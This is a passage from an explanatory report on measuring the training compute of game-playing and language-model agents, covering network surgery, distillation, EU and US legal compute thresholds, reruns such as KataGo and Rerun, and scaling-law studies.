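Adding units to a layer is the simplest case. Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ from inputs x, and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂. Surgery fills the new rows of W₁ and B₁ with random numbers and the new columns of W₂ with zeros. The next layer multiplies the new units' outputs by zero, so z stays the same and the agent plays exactly as before. Further training can then change the zeros and put the new units to use. If those columns held random numbers instead, noise would spread through the network, and the resulting large gradients would destroy what the agent had learned. When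 a change to the game or the actions made an exact match impossible, the developers used an approximation.

Berner and colleagues report more than twenty surgeries and many failed attempts. Their dated list has only 15 entries after the start of the run, though several combine more than one change. The largest surgery, in August 2018, doubled the size of the network's memory layer. The last one moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before it played the world champions.

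Developers traditionally report only the final run because its compute is much easier to count than the rest of the project's. Berner and colleagues say that surgery makes the line between the two "much fuzzier". Suppose a team uses 300 petaflop/s-days before a new version of the game comes out and 500 after. The project uses 800 in total, but the team reports all 800 only if it carries the weights over. If it starts again, it reports 500, and the first 300 count as an earlier experiment.

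OpenAI Five's published compute total includes months of training on outdated versions of the game. It also includes trials of different settings on the live agent, which another project might have counted as research. But it leaves out all training before the last restart.

With restarts, a total for the final run alone would have left out far more of the training. By what Berner and colleagues call a naive comparison, twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months, and that total would have covered only the last two.

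### Weights from an earlier model

Surgery carried weights from one version of an agent to the next. A language-model agent usually starts with weights from a pretrained model, and if the total leaves out the compute used to train that model, the agent can appear to have required very little compute.

DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented example. Once DeepSeek had the base model, reinforcement learning and creating the fine-tuning data took about 46,000 H800-hours, which would cost $92,000 at $2 per hour. The base model itself took about 60 times as many hours, and a team starting from random weights would have to repeat both parts. Whether to count the hours for R1-Zero as well depends on whether one regards it as an experiment or as a step towards R1.

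Epoch AI's database has one column for a model's total training compute, which includes the compute used to train any pretrained model it contains, and another for fine-tuning compute. Comparing one model's fine-tuning figure with another's total would make the first look far more efficient than it is.

However, totals that include the base model can't be added together. If ten agents start from the same base model, adding their totals counts its pretraining ten times, although it happened once. Each total covers the compute used to produce one set of weights, so a company's overall compute use needs a separate count.

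### Data from a larger model

A developer can also benefit from another model's training without having its weights. In distillation, a student model learns from text or other outputs that a teacher model, usually a larger one, produces. The student's training may need little compute because the teacher has already learned to do the task.

Epoch AI mentions a recent case. Anthropic has said that MiniMax ran a large distillation campaign against its Claude models and extracted more than 13 million exchanges. No compute figure accompanies the claim, but a rough calculation shows how little the learning could cost. If each exchange had 5,000 tokens, the whole set would contain 65 billion. A student with 10 billion active parameters would need:

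6 × 10^10 × 6.5 × 10^10 = 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP

At Epoch AI's midpoint price, that is about $10,000. If the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, generating the text would have taken about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, over three times as much as training the student on it. Pretraining the same teacher on 10 trillion tokens would have taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 1,500 times as much as training the student. These sizes are assumptions, and nobody outside MiniMax can say how much its published models gained from the exchanges.

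An analyst could count only the compute for the student's updates, add the teacher's forward passes that generated the training text, or add the teacher's own training as well. The second option is hard to apply to a closed teacher, because outsiders don't know how many parameters it uses per token. The third has the same drawback as including a base model's training, because a single teacher may be used to train thousands of students.

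Some distillation may be accidental. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but treats this as very weak evidence, because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

### Legal definitions

Several laws now use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, so they have had to define which computation counts as training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, states that the total includes activities intended to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

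The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a more detailed list:

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Passes that update the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
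| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation | No |
| Tests that don't improve the model | No |
| Repeating forward passes to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find those ten. The forward passes in rollouts should also count, since the agent learns from text it has generated itself, although the Commission's list doesn't name them. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

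The Commission uses a narrower count for models without systemic risk, limited to compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It generally regards a model as general-purpose if this count exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language or can generate images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or video games is outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero would fall outside them no matter how its search was counted.

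The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold and a much shorter rule. The statute, in the copy hosted by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the remaining category, "other material modifications".

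This definition covers reinforcement learning, but it doesn't specify whether that includes the rollouts or only the updates. It also doesn't specify whether a teacher's forward passes count as part of the student's training. The definition refers to integer operations, and ordinary game and tool software runs largely on integers, so simulation compute might count too if running the environment is part of reinforcement learning.

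New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The legislature replaced the version it first passed. The new definition has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also includes the original run and later changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A federal bill from July 2026 uses nearly the same formula (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

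The earlier New York version, by contrast, covered some models distilled from frontier models even if their own training had used far less compute, as the National Law Review explains. This avoided having to estimate the teacher's share, since the authorities would have needed to know only that the teacher was a frontier model.

### One agent under each definition

An invented agent shows how far these rules can diverge. It has 100 billion active parameters. A private teacher with a trillion active parameters wrote example solutions for it, and the developer kept half of them. The developer also discarded half of the text from the agent's rollouts. Leaving out attention, the work was:

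| Work | Calculation | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6.0 |
| Teacher writes 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 | 2.0 |
| Agent learns from 0.5 trillion of them | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11 | 0.3 |
| Agent processes 5 trillion tokens in rollouts | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 |
| Agent learns from 2.5 trillion of them | 6 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^12 | 1.5 |
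| Failed and exploratory runs | Assumed | 20 |
| Training the teacher on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 | 120 |

The definitions give these totals, in the same unit:

| Definition | Total | Threshold | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, weight updates only | 7.8 | 0.1 | Yes: general-purpose |
| EU, cumulative, teacher's text kept private | 10.8 | 10 | Yes: presumed systemic risk |
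| EU, cumulative, teacher's text made public | 8.8 | 10 | No |
| California and New York, weight updates only | 7.8 | 100 | No |
| California and New York, with rollouts and teacher's text | 10.8 | 100 | No |
| Everything listed above | 150.8 | None | – |

Under the EU rules, whether the agent reaches the threshold depends on the 2 × 10^24 FLOP used to run a different model, its teacher. If the teacher's text is publicly accessible, the same agent falls below the threshold.

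The total is also close enough to the threshold for estimation error to matter. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the true total is 10.8, a developer could report as little as 8.3 in good faith.

The Commission's formula for counting operations multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a forward and backward pass combined. This works for pretraining, where every forward pass has a backward pass. But generating the rollouts and the teacher's text takes only forward passes, so applying the formula literally would triple their compute and raise the total from 10.8 to 16.8.

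In the United States, the agent is far below the threshold on any of these readings. If every entry were ten times as large, counting only the updates would give 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but including the rollouts and the teacher's text would give 1.08 × 10^26, which is above it. The developer would need to know which count applies, and the definitions don't specify. Under New York's earlier version, even the original agent might have been covered, because its teacher took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

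The results change again if the developer obtained the pretrained model from another company. The EU's cumulative total stays at 10.8 because it includes the compute used to train the original model. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company modifying a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Here that threshold is 2.0, a third of 6.0. The developer's own work comes to 1.8 if only updates count and 4.8 if the rollouts and the teacher's text count too, so whether it takes on those obligations depends on which of the Commission's two measures applies.

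Under a separate test in California's law, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. In the tenfold example, the other company would have supplied 6 × 10^25 operations and the developer at most 4.8 × 10^25. On a plain reading, the finished agent could be a frontier model without its maker being a frontier developer. A regulator might object that the threshold itself includes the original training run, whoever carried it out.

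## Does a result require the compute it used?

Figures for training compute easily turn into claims about what a task needs. OpenAI Five used 770 petaflop/s-days of optimization compute before it beat the world champions at Dota 2, so it is tempting to conclude that beating them takes about that much. The argument runs:

1. A system reached performance level L.
2. Its training run used an amount of compute C.
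3. No cheaper route to L existed.
4. Therefore L requires C.

A developer's report can establish what level an agent reached and how much compute the developer used to train it. Concluding that the level required that much compute also means claiming that no method could have reached that level with less. The compute figure can't support that claim, because it covers only the method the developer used.

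What does follow is that C was enough with the methods and starting materials of that run, which we can call M:

compute required for L with M ≤ C

M covers everything the team brought to the run, including its code, training settings, network design, pretrained weights, recorded human games and knowledge of the task. Because training involves chance, the same compute might not be enough to reproduce the result if the run were repeated.

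The compute used can exceed the compute required even if the methods stay the same, because developers rarely test a system at the moment it reaches the level of performance in question. OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, a Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018 and beat the champions in April 2019. It may have become good enough to beat them at any point in between, and 770 petaflop/s-days is its total training compute up to the day of the match. A tight deadline can also increase the compute used, because finishing sooner usually takes more compute.

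Some research papers also infer the compute required from the compute used. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) write that with current methods "the resources required by mastering a game are often proportional to" its complexity. Their evidence is a list of the hardware that AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used. The hardware listed for AlphaGo, 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPU cores, was used to run the network and its search rather than to train the network. The same paper presents a StarCraft II agent that trained on far less hardware than AlphaStar.

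### OpenAI Five, trained again

OpenAI Five's developers later trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final versions of the game, the network architecture and the training code. Training Rerun took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of optimization compute (about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP), roughly a fifth of what the first agent had used. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

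With the final methods, 150 petaflop/s-days was more than enough to match OpenAI Five, since Rerun had clearly passed that level by the time training stopped. If win rates follow TrueSkill's usual bell curve, a 98% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 20 points. Berner and colleagues expected Rerun to keep improving, and they describe its schedule of training settings as "far from optimized" because this was only their second run on such a scale.

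Rerun used 51,200 CPU cores for about two months, while the original used at least 80,000 for 180 days of training. Rerun's total in core-days is again a fifth or less of the original's, so the saving didn't come from moving work to the machines that played the games.

The end date of 12 June 2019 for Rerun is probably a misprint. Berner and colleagues give 12 July in an appendix, which makes the run 55 days long, close to the stated two months. Their schedule also includes a change of settings on day 42, which would fall after 12 June. The compute total doesn't depend on the dates.

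Much of the difference comes from the original run's history. OpenAI Five had gone through 220,076 iterations by 5 April 2019, while Rerun needed only about 56,000. The original run included training on outdated versions of the game and trials of settings. It also lost several hours after each surgery, when its developers set the learning rate to zero and the system computed gradients without changing the weights. Carrying the old weights forward may have limited the agent's final skill too, since it levelled off below Rerun.

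Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI could not have trained Rerun in the first place, because the first run provided the lessons behind the final code and environment, "without which it would not be possible to train Rerun".

Rerun didn't show that 150 petaflop/s-days was enough for a team with only the knowledge OpenAI had in June 2018. Starting from that knowledge, OpenAI succeeded using 770 petaflop/s-days, plus whatever earlier experiments had used. But this doesn't show that learning the same lessons required that much compute. The team might have learned some of them from smaller experiments. Others needed a strong agent, because some game features matter only at a high level of play and the team couldn't have tested them by starting from scratch each time. Nobody knows how much of the 770 petaflop/s-days was necessary for learning what Rerun depended on.

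The compute required depends on whether a team already has the final code. A team copying the system with that code doesn't need to learn those lessons again, so 150 is the relevant upper bound. The original project is a better guide for a team starting on an unfamiliar game, although the compute used for research varies too much for a single project to set a reliable multiple.

Starting with the final environment, which included every item, also caused a problem. One item, Divine Rapier, set off a feedback loop that made the agent weaker. When the developers banned the item, the agent kept improving. The first agent had avoided the problem, possibly because it received the item late, after its rewards had shifted from each hero's own success to the whole team's. The order in which an agent encounters parts of a task can therefore affect how much compute it needs.

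### Go with a fiftieth of the computation

Rerun came from the same team as the original and reused its work. Go offers a test by a different developer. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, which learned from random play using the general approach of AlphaZero. The closest comparison is with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. Both systems trained on NVIDIA V100 chips:

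| System | V100 GPUs | Days | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 | 13–14 | 74 |
| KataGo | About 27 | 19 | 1.4 |

KataGo also reached at least the same level. In three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, it won 239 games in the match with equal numbers of search steps, and 246 and 254 in the two with equal thinking time. These results imply a lead of roughly 70 to 100 Elo points.

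The GPU-years differ by a factor of about 50. To check that this wasn't only a difference in hardware use, Wu also estimated the total arithmetic in self-play by multiplying the number of network evaluations by a rough figure for the arithmetic in each, based on the network's depth and the square of its width. This also gave a factor of about 50. ELF OpenGo's 74 GPU-years were therefore far more than its level of play required, at least for a developer with KataGo's methods.

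To find out where the gain came from, Wu removed one change at a time in training runs of about two days. He then estimated how much longer training took to reach the same strength without it:

| Change | Specific to Go? | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and full searches | No | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the wasted tries from the training data | No | 1.25 |
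| Giving the network information about the whole board | No | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | Yes | 1.55 |

Mixing quick and deep searches addresses a conflict in AlphaZero's training. Each self-play game provides a move to learn from on every turn but only one result. Quick searches are better for learning who will win because they let more games finish, but learning which moves are good takes deeper searches. KataGo made a full search on a quarter of its turns, trained only on those turns, and played the rest quickly.

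Predicting ownership helps because the errors in the prediction show where the network misjudged the board, which a win or loss doesn't. Ownership prediction is specific to Go, although Wu suggests that predicting the parts of a result could help in other tasks. The Go-specific inputs include the number of empty points around a group of stones and whether the opponent can capture the group in a sequence called a ladder.

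Multiplied together, the speed-ups from the four general changes come to about 3.6, those from the two Go-specific changes to about 2.6, and those from all six to 9.1. That leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because the benefit of several changes was still growing when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remainder to differences in engineering.

Two other differences probably contributed. KataGo began with a small network that needed about 1/24 as much arithmetic per evaluation as its final one. Once training was under way, its searches had an average limit of 400 positions, while ELF OpenGo ran 1,600 search steps per move. The short runs compared KataGo's mixture of search limits only with fixed limits of 100 to 600, so they couldn't measure the benefit of using fewer than 1,600 steps.

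Without the Go-specific changes, KataGo might have needed about 2.6 times as much compute, still almost 20 times less than ELF OpenGo used. This estimate assumes that the effects multiply and stay the same over a longer run, and neither is certain.

### Why the comparison with AlphaZero is looser

Wu puts AlphaZero's Go training at 41 TPU-years. Dividing this by KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years gives a ratio of 29, but this doesn't measure how much less compute KataGo used, because the chips are different. The 41 TPU-year figure is also uncertain, since the 170,000 TPU-hours of self-play in DeepMind's 2017 paper come to only about 19 TPU-years.

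The relative strength of KataGo and AlphaZero is unknown. Wu could test KataGo against ELF OpenGo because ELF OpenGo's code and trained network were public, but he reports no match against AlphaZero. He says he lacked the resources to reproduce the infrastructure of thousands of chips for a precise comparison. KataGo's result therefore shows that reaching ELF OpenGo's level takes much less than 74 GPU-years, but it doesn't show how much compute is needed to reach AlphaZero's.

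The comparison with Leela Zero, another public reimplementation, falls between these two. Volunteers trained it over several years. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about a tenth as much self-play computation to reach the same strength, although he had to fill gaps in Leela Zero's records. Leela Zero also learned from some games played by early ELF OpenGo networks, and including the compute used to generate them would make KataGo's advantage larger. But bugs slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training, so some of its compute reflects mistakes rather than the method.

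### A smaller league for StarCraft

For StarCraft II, the difference in level is harder to set aside. Han and colleagues trained TStarBot-X with a league of agents like AlphaStar's, on much less hardware. They converted AlphaStar's published figures to the same units as their own:

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,072 TPU cores (1,536 chips) | 144 V100 GPUs |
| Training time | 44 days | 57 days |
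| CPU cores | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Timesteps processed by the learners per second | 600,000 | 20,000 |
| Network parameters | 139 million | 20 million |
| Races played | 3 | 1 (Zerg) |
| Maps | 4 | 1 |

AlphaStar used about eight times as many chip-days as TStarBot-X. The difference in arithmetic was probably much larger, because AlphaStar's learners processed about 23 times as many timesteps over the whole run and its networks had seven times as many parameters. If arithmetic per timestep grows in proportion to parameters, AlphaStar's learners did about 160 times as much. A third of that, for one of the three races, would still be about 50 times as much as TStarBot-X used.

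TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four people, two ranked Master and two ranked Grandmaster, the highest rank. The agent had no official rank itself, because Han and colleagues couldn't enter it in the game's public league. It played one race on one map, whereas AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races. AlphaStar's final version also had to view the game through a movable camera, as people do, and TStarBot-X did not. Its result shows that a strong but narrower agent needs far less compute than AlphaStar used, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar's full result could be matched with less.

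Han and colleagues also tried AlphaStar's own methods on their hardware, and the results provide some evidence for the premise that there was no way to use less compute. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks and explored little else. Training the agents meant to find its weaknesses for as many steps as in AlphaStar's league would have taken more than ten days per round, and with fewer steps these agents were too weak to keep up with the main agent.

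One thirtieth of AlphaStar's processing speed may therefore be too little for those methods to work. But the experiment doesn't show what speed, between a thirtieth and the full speed, would be enough. Its starting agent was also weaker than AlphaStar's, with a smaller network trained on fewer human games.

TStarBot-X's developers got past this problem partly by using more human knowledge. They trained some opponents on particular strategies taken from human games and wrote rules for a few situations, such as which building to make after seeing enemy aircraft. They also penalized the agent for moving too far from its own recent behaviour. Another team might have used more compute for exploration instead of writing rules, so the compute used partly reflects how much human knowledge the developers chose to build into the agent.

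### Chess for $43.20

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) examines how strong an AlphaZero-style player could become on a small budget. Training took 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. It included 3.25 million games and an estimated 100 billion search simulations.

AlphaZero's 44 million chess games, at about 90 moves per game and 800 simulations per move, took 3.2 × 10^12 simulations, roughly 30 times as many as the low-compute player's self-play. By the rough measure Wu used for Go, each evaluation in AlphaZero's larger network also took almost four times as much arithmetic. The low-compute player's self-play therefore used less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that AlphaZero's did.

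Braun doesn't report a match against AlphaZero. The final player had a rating of 3,251 Elo, based on games against Stockfish 13 with a fixed limit on how many positions it could examine. In the hardest test, where Stockfish could examine 200,000 positions per move, the player won 25 games, drew 56 and lost 19. Its rating was roughly 400 points below the top of the Stockfish scale used for the ratings, and a player rated 400 points below its opponent would be expected to score about 9%.

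More training seemed unlikely to close this gap. The player's improvement had slowed, and Braun expected further training to add tens of Elo points, not hundreds. Larger gains would probably require changes such as a larger network or deeper searches during self-play. If that is right, this method would not reach the higher level with any amount of compute, and the compute required for that level is undefined until someone specifies a different method.

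The chess project also shows that a technique that saves compute in one game may not do so in another. KataGo's mixture of quick and full searches isn't specific to Go, but Braun tried a version of it in chess and dropped it. Chess games are shorter than Go games, so finishing one already took little compute, and the quick searches used 43% of the search effort on positions that the system mostly discarded. Other ideas from KataGo, including starting with a small network, worked well enough to keep.

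As with Rerun, the $43.20 excludes the experiments used to develop the final method. Braun describes the figure as the cost of executing the recipe "rather than discovering it".

### What counts as the same level

These comparisons all depend on what L includes. For example, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions at a restricted version of the game. It could use only 17 of the 117 heroes, and its developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules also chose its items.

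Berner and colleagues tested how much more training an agent would need with a larger set of heroes. In early training, an agent with 80 heroes progressed at about 0.8 times the speed of one with 17. They suggest that an agent with the larger set could reach a similar skill with about 20% more training, though a speed of 0.8 implies 25%. For Rerun, these increases would raise the training compute from 150 petaflop/s-days to between 180 and 190.

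That estimate is probably too low for an agent that plays all 80 heroes well. To compare the agents fairly, the developers tested each with the same five heroes. The test therefore measured how much learning about the other heroes slowed progress with those five, not how well the agent played the other 75. The experiment also covered only early training, and Berner and colleagues note that the slowdown could worsen later.

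The level a system reaches also depends on how much computation it may use when it plays. With the same weights, Braun's chess player had a rating of about 1,660 without searching, about 2,460 with 100 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000. A weaker network can make up part of the difference by searching more, so the training compute required to reach 3,000 Elo is undefined unless the standard also limits search.

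### When the standard is robustness

Most claims about an agent's skill level describe its average results against some group of opponents. After the championship match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, but excluding those, it still won 99.0%. Judged by average results, the agent was clearly superhuman.

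A stricter standard is that no opponent can beat the agent reliably. An agent that always beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth has an average win rate of 99% but fails this standard. In the public games, 29 of 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, with 42 losses in total. Those losses barely change the average, but an agent meant to withstand every opponent would have to overcome whatever weaknesses those teams had found.

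An agent that wins at least 90% of its games against every opponent also wins at least 90% on average. Reaching a given win rate against every opponent therefore takes at least as much compute as reaching it on average, if the opponents and methods are the same. How much more it takes depends on whether further training of the same kind removes the agent's weaknesses against particular opponents.

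KataGo's later history suggests that a result may not require the compute it used. By 2023, KataGo's latest networks had trained for more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, about 29 times the 513 it took to pass ELF OpenGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes opponents that lost to amateurs but still beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at settings where it was stronger than any human. Even versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist such opponents remained vulnerable.

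KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years are good evidence of how little compute it can take to beat ELF OpenGo, but almost no evidence of how much it takes to play Go without a serious weakness. The later total of 41 GPU-years isn't an upper bound for the latter, because the run still produced a player with a serious weakness. But a robust player doesn't necessarily require more than 41 GPU-years, since a different training method might produce one with less.

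Robustness is also harder to confirm than an average win rate. A developer can measure the win rate by playing enough games, but can't test a Go program against every possible opponent. If a search for a winning opponent fails, the program may be robust or the search may have been too weak. A standard for robustness therefore has to specify how hard attackers must try to beat the program. The compute required to meet that standard may rise as attackers get better, even though the rules of Go stay the same.

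## Predicting required compute from scaling curves

A series of runs with the same methods but different amounts of compute is better evidence of the compute required than a single run, because it shows how performance changes with compute. Researchers can read off the least compute that reached each level of performance. If a simple formula fits the points, they call it a scaling law and can use it to estimate the compute required for levels that no run has reached.

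A network that is too small stops improving early, and one that is too large learns slowly for the compute it uses. To get the points for a scaling curve, researchers therefore train networks of several sizes, test each at many stages of training and keep only the best result for each amount of compute. These results form the compute frontier. For the methods tried, the frontier usually gives a much tighter upper bound on the compute required than a single run does.

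### Hex on small and large boards

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured such frontiers for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the problem as well as the compute. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots and rated them by playing them against one another. He set perfect play at zero Elo using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Training took only about 500 GPU-hours in total.

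On every board, the frontier starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. With Jones's fitted values, the rising part is:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board width − 4,400

Setting Elo to zero in the formula gives the compute required for perfect play. On a 9×9 board this is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and each additional row and column multiplies it by 7. Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and found that it predicted the frontiers on larger boards, more accurately as he added boards to the fit. For an 11×11 board, the formula gives 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Nobody could check that figure against MoHex, which plays perfectly only on boards up to 9×9.

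Small experiments can be misleading because the curve starts flat. According to the same fit, agents on the 9×9 board don't improve on random play until they have used about 4 × 10^12 FLOP. A researcher who stopped before that point would see no benefit from extra compute and might conclude that the method didn't work.

In the rising part of the curve, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo. Jones's summary is that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of their games. The fitted slope implies slightly more, since doubling the compute adds about 150 Elo, which corresponds to winning 70% of games.

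### Training compute against compute at play

These agents all searched a tree of 64 positions before each move. Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions on the 9×9 board and found that training compute and search compute could replace each other. Ten times as much training compute let an agent reach the same Elo with about a fifteenth of the search, so an agent that had needed 64 positions per move would need about four. More training can't reduce the search below one position.

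The combination of training and search that uses the least compute overall depends on how much the agent will play. Suppose training takes T and all the agent's later games take P. Training ten times as long changes the total from T + P to 10T + P/15, which is lower only if P is more than about 9.6 times T. A developer who wants to win one match should therefore train less and search more, while one who expects millions of users should do the opposite.

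### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did a similar study with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board on each turn and try to line up five tokens. They trained small AlphaZero networks with layers of 4 to 256 units for up to 10,000 steps and repeated each run six times. They rated 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. Their compute figures count only self-play, which took about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass.

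They express the results as playing strength, which is defined so that a player with twice an opponent's strength wins two games for every one it loses. Elo is 400 times the logarithm of strength, so a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute means that strength grows as a power of compute:

| Relationship | Exponent, Connect Four | Exponent, Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength with network size, compute unlimited | 0.88 | 0.87 |
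| Strength with compute, best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best network size with compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The close agreement is striking because the two games have very different numbers of legal moves, but it doesn't extend to Hex. An exponent of 0.55 means 220 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's figure. A gain of 500 Elo takes about ten times as much compute in Hex and almost 190 times as much in these games. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they mention as possible reasons that the games differ and that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. A forecast that used the slope from another game could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

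According to the last row of the table, a network trained with ten times the compute should be about four times as large, and training should end long before the network stops improving. Training a small network until its progress levels off uses more compute than a larger network would need to reach the same performance.

By this rule, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had networks up to a hundred times too small for their training compute. Neumann and Gros treat this comparison cautiously because Go, chess and shogi are much larger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. The rule also ignores an advantage of small networks, which can search more positions in a fixed thinking time.

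*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a later study of the same algorithm, notes that developers can use such curves to set a compute budget before training, based on the level of performance they want.

### When the score is a poor scale

Elo suits games between two players. For an agent that plays alone, the only performance measure is usually average reward, which may not rise smoothly with compute. In a game with 10 points behind an easy door and 1,000 behind a hard one, the average reward could stay near 10 for most of training and then jump within a few hours, even though the agent had been getting steadily closer to opening the hard door. A curve fitted to the flat part would not predict the jump.

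*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaces reward with a measure called intrinsic performance, which is the least compute needed to reach a given reward with any network in a family of different sizes. If averaging 10 points takes at least 10^15 FLOP and averaging 500 takes at least 10^17, the intrinsic performances of those two reward levels are 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP. A sudden jump in reward becomes a steady climb in intrinsic performance, because the new scale measures how much compute each level takes.

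Intrinsic performance is the compute required to reach a given reward with a fixed family of networks and training method. Hilton and colleagues found that, in a range of environments, it follows power laws in network size and in the number of interactions with the environment. The best network size also grew as a power of compute, as it did for AlphaZero. However, a reward level has no intrinsic performance until someone reaches it, so the method can't be used to predict how much compute an unreached reward will take.

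They also studied the horizon length of a task, roughly how far ahead an action's consequences extend. With a long horizon, each reward depends on many actions, so it is harder to tell which of them helped, and the agent probably needs more experience to find out. In a toy task based on pictures of handwritten digits, changing the horizon mostly changed the coefficient k in this relationship and left the exponent a almost alone:

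best network size = k × compute^a

For example, if the exponent is 0.5 and a longer horizon halves k, a network of a given size becomes the best choice at four times the compute. The network is the same size, so nearly all the extra compute goes into four times as many samples. The factor wouldn't depend on network size, so a researcher could measure it on small networks and apply it to large ones. This is encouraging for tasks that take an agent hours or days, but the evidence comes from a toy problem.

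*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives further evidence that the choice of performance scale matters. It adapts Elo to agents that play alone and reports that curves fitted to this score extrapolated well, unlike curves fitted to average reward. It criticizes the earlier game and single-agent studies for not testing their laws' predictions. This is somewhat unfair to Jones, who predicted performance on large boards from results on small ones. The paper also argues that there are no scaling laws for arbitrary environments, so a smooth curve in one game does not guarantee one in another.

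### An S-curve for language models

For language models trained by reinforcement learning, researchers often measure the pass rate, the share of attempts that give a correct answer. It can't exceed 100%, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute must fail eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve:

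R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute that produces half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems from the training collection and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem. In the main test of prediction, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the curve, which had a ceiling of 0.645.

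A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves everything. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645. The S-curve is therefore the better choice for this run, although the test covered only a doubling of compute. For a larger model, the researchers fitted the S-curve to 16,000 hours and extrapolated it to 45,000, a factor of almost three.

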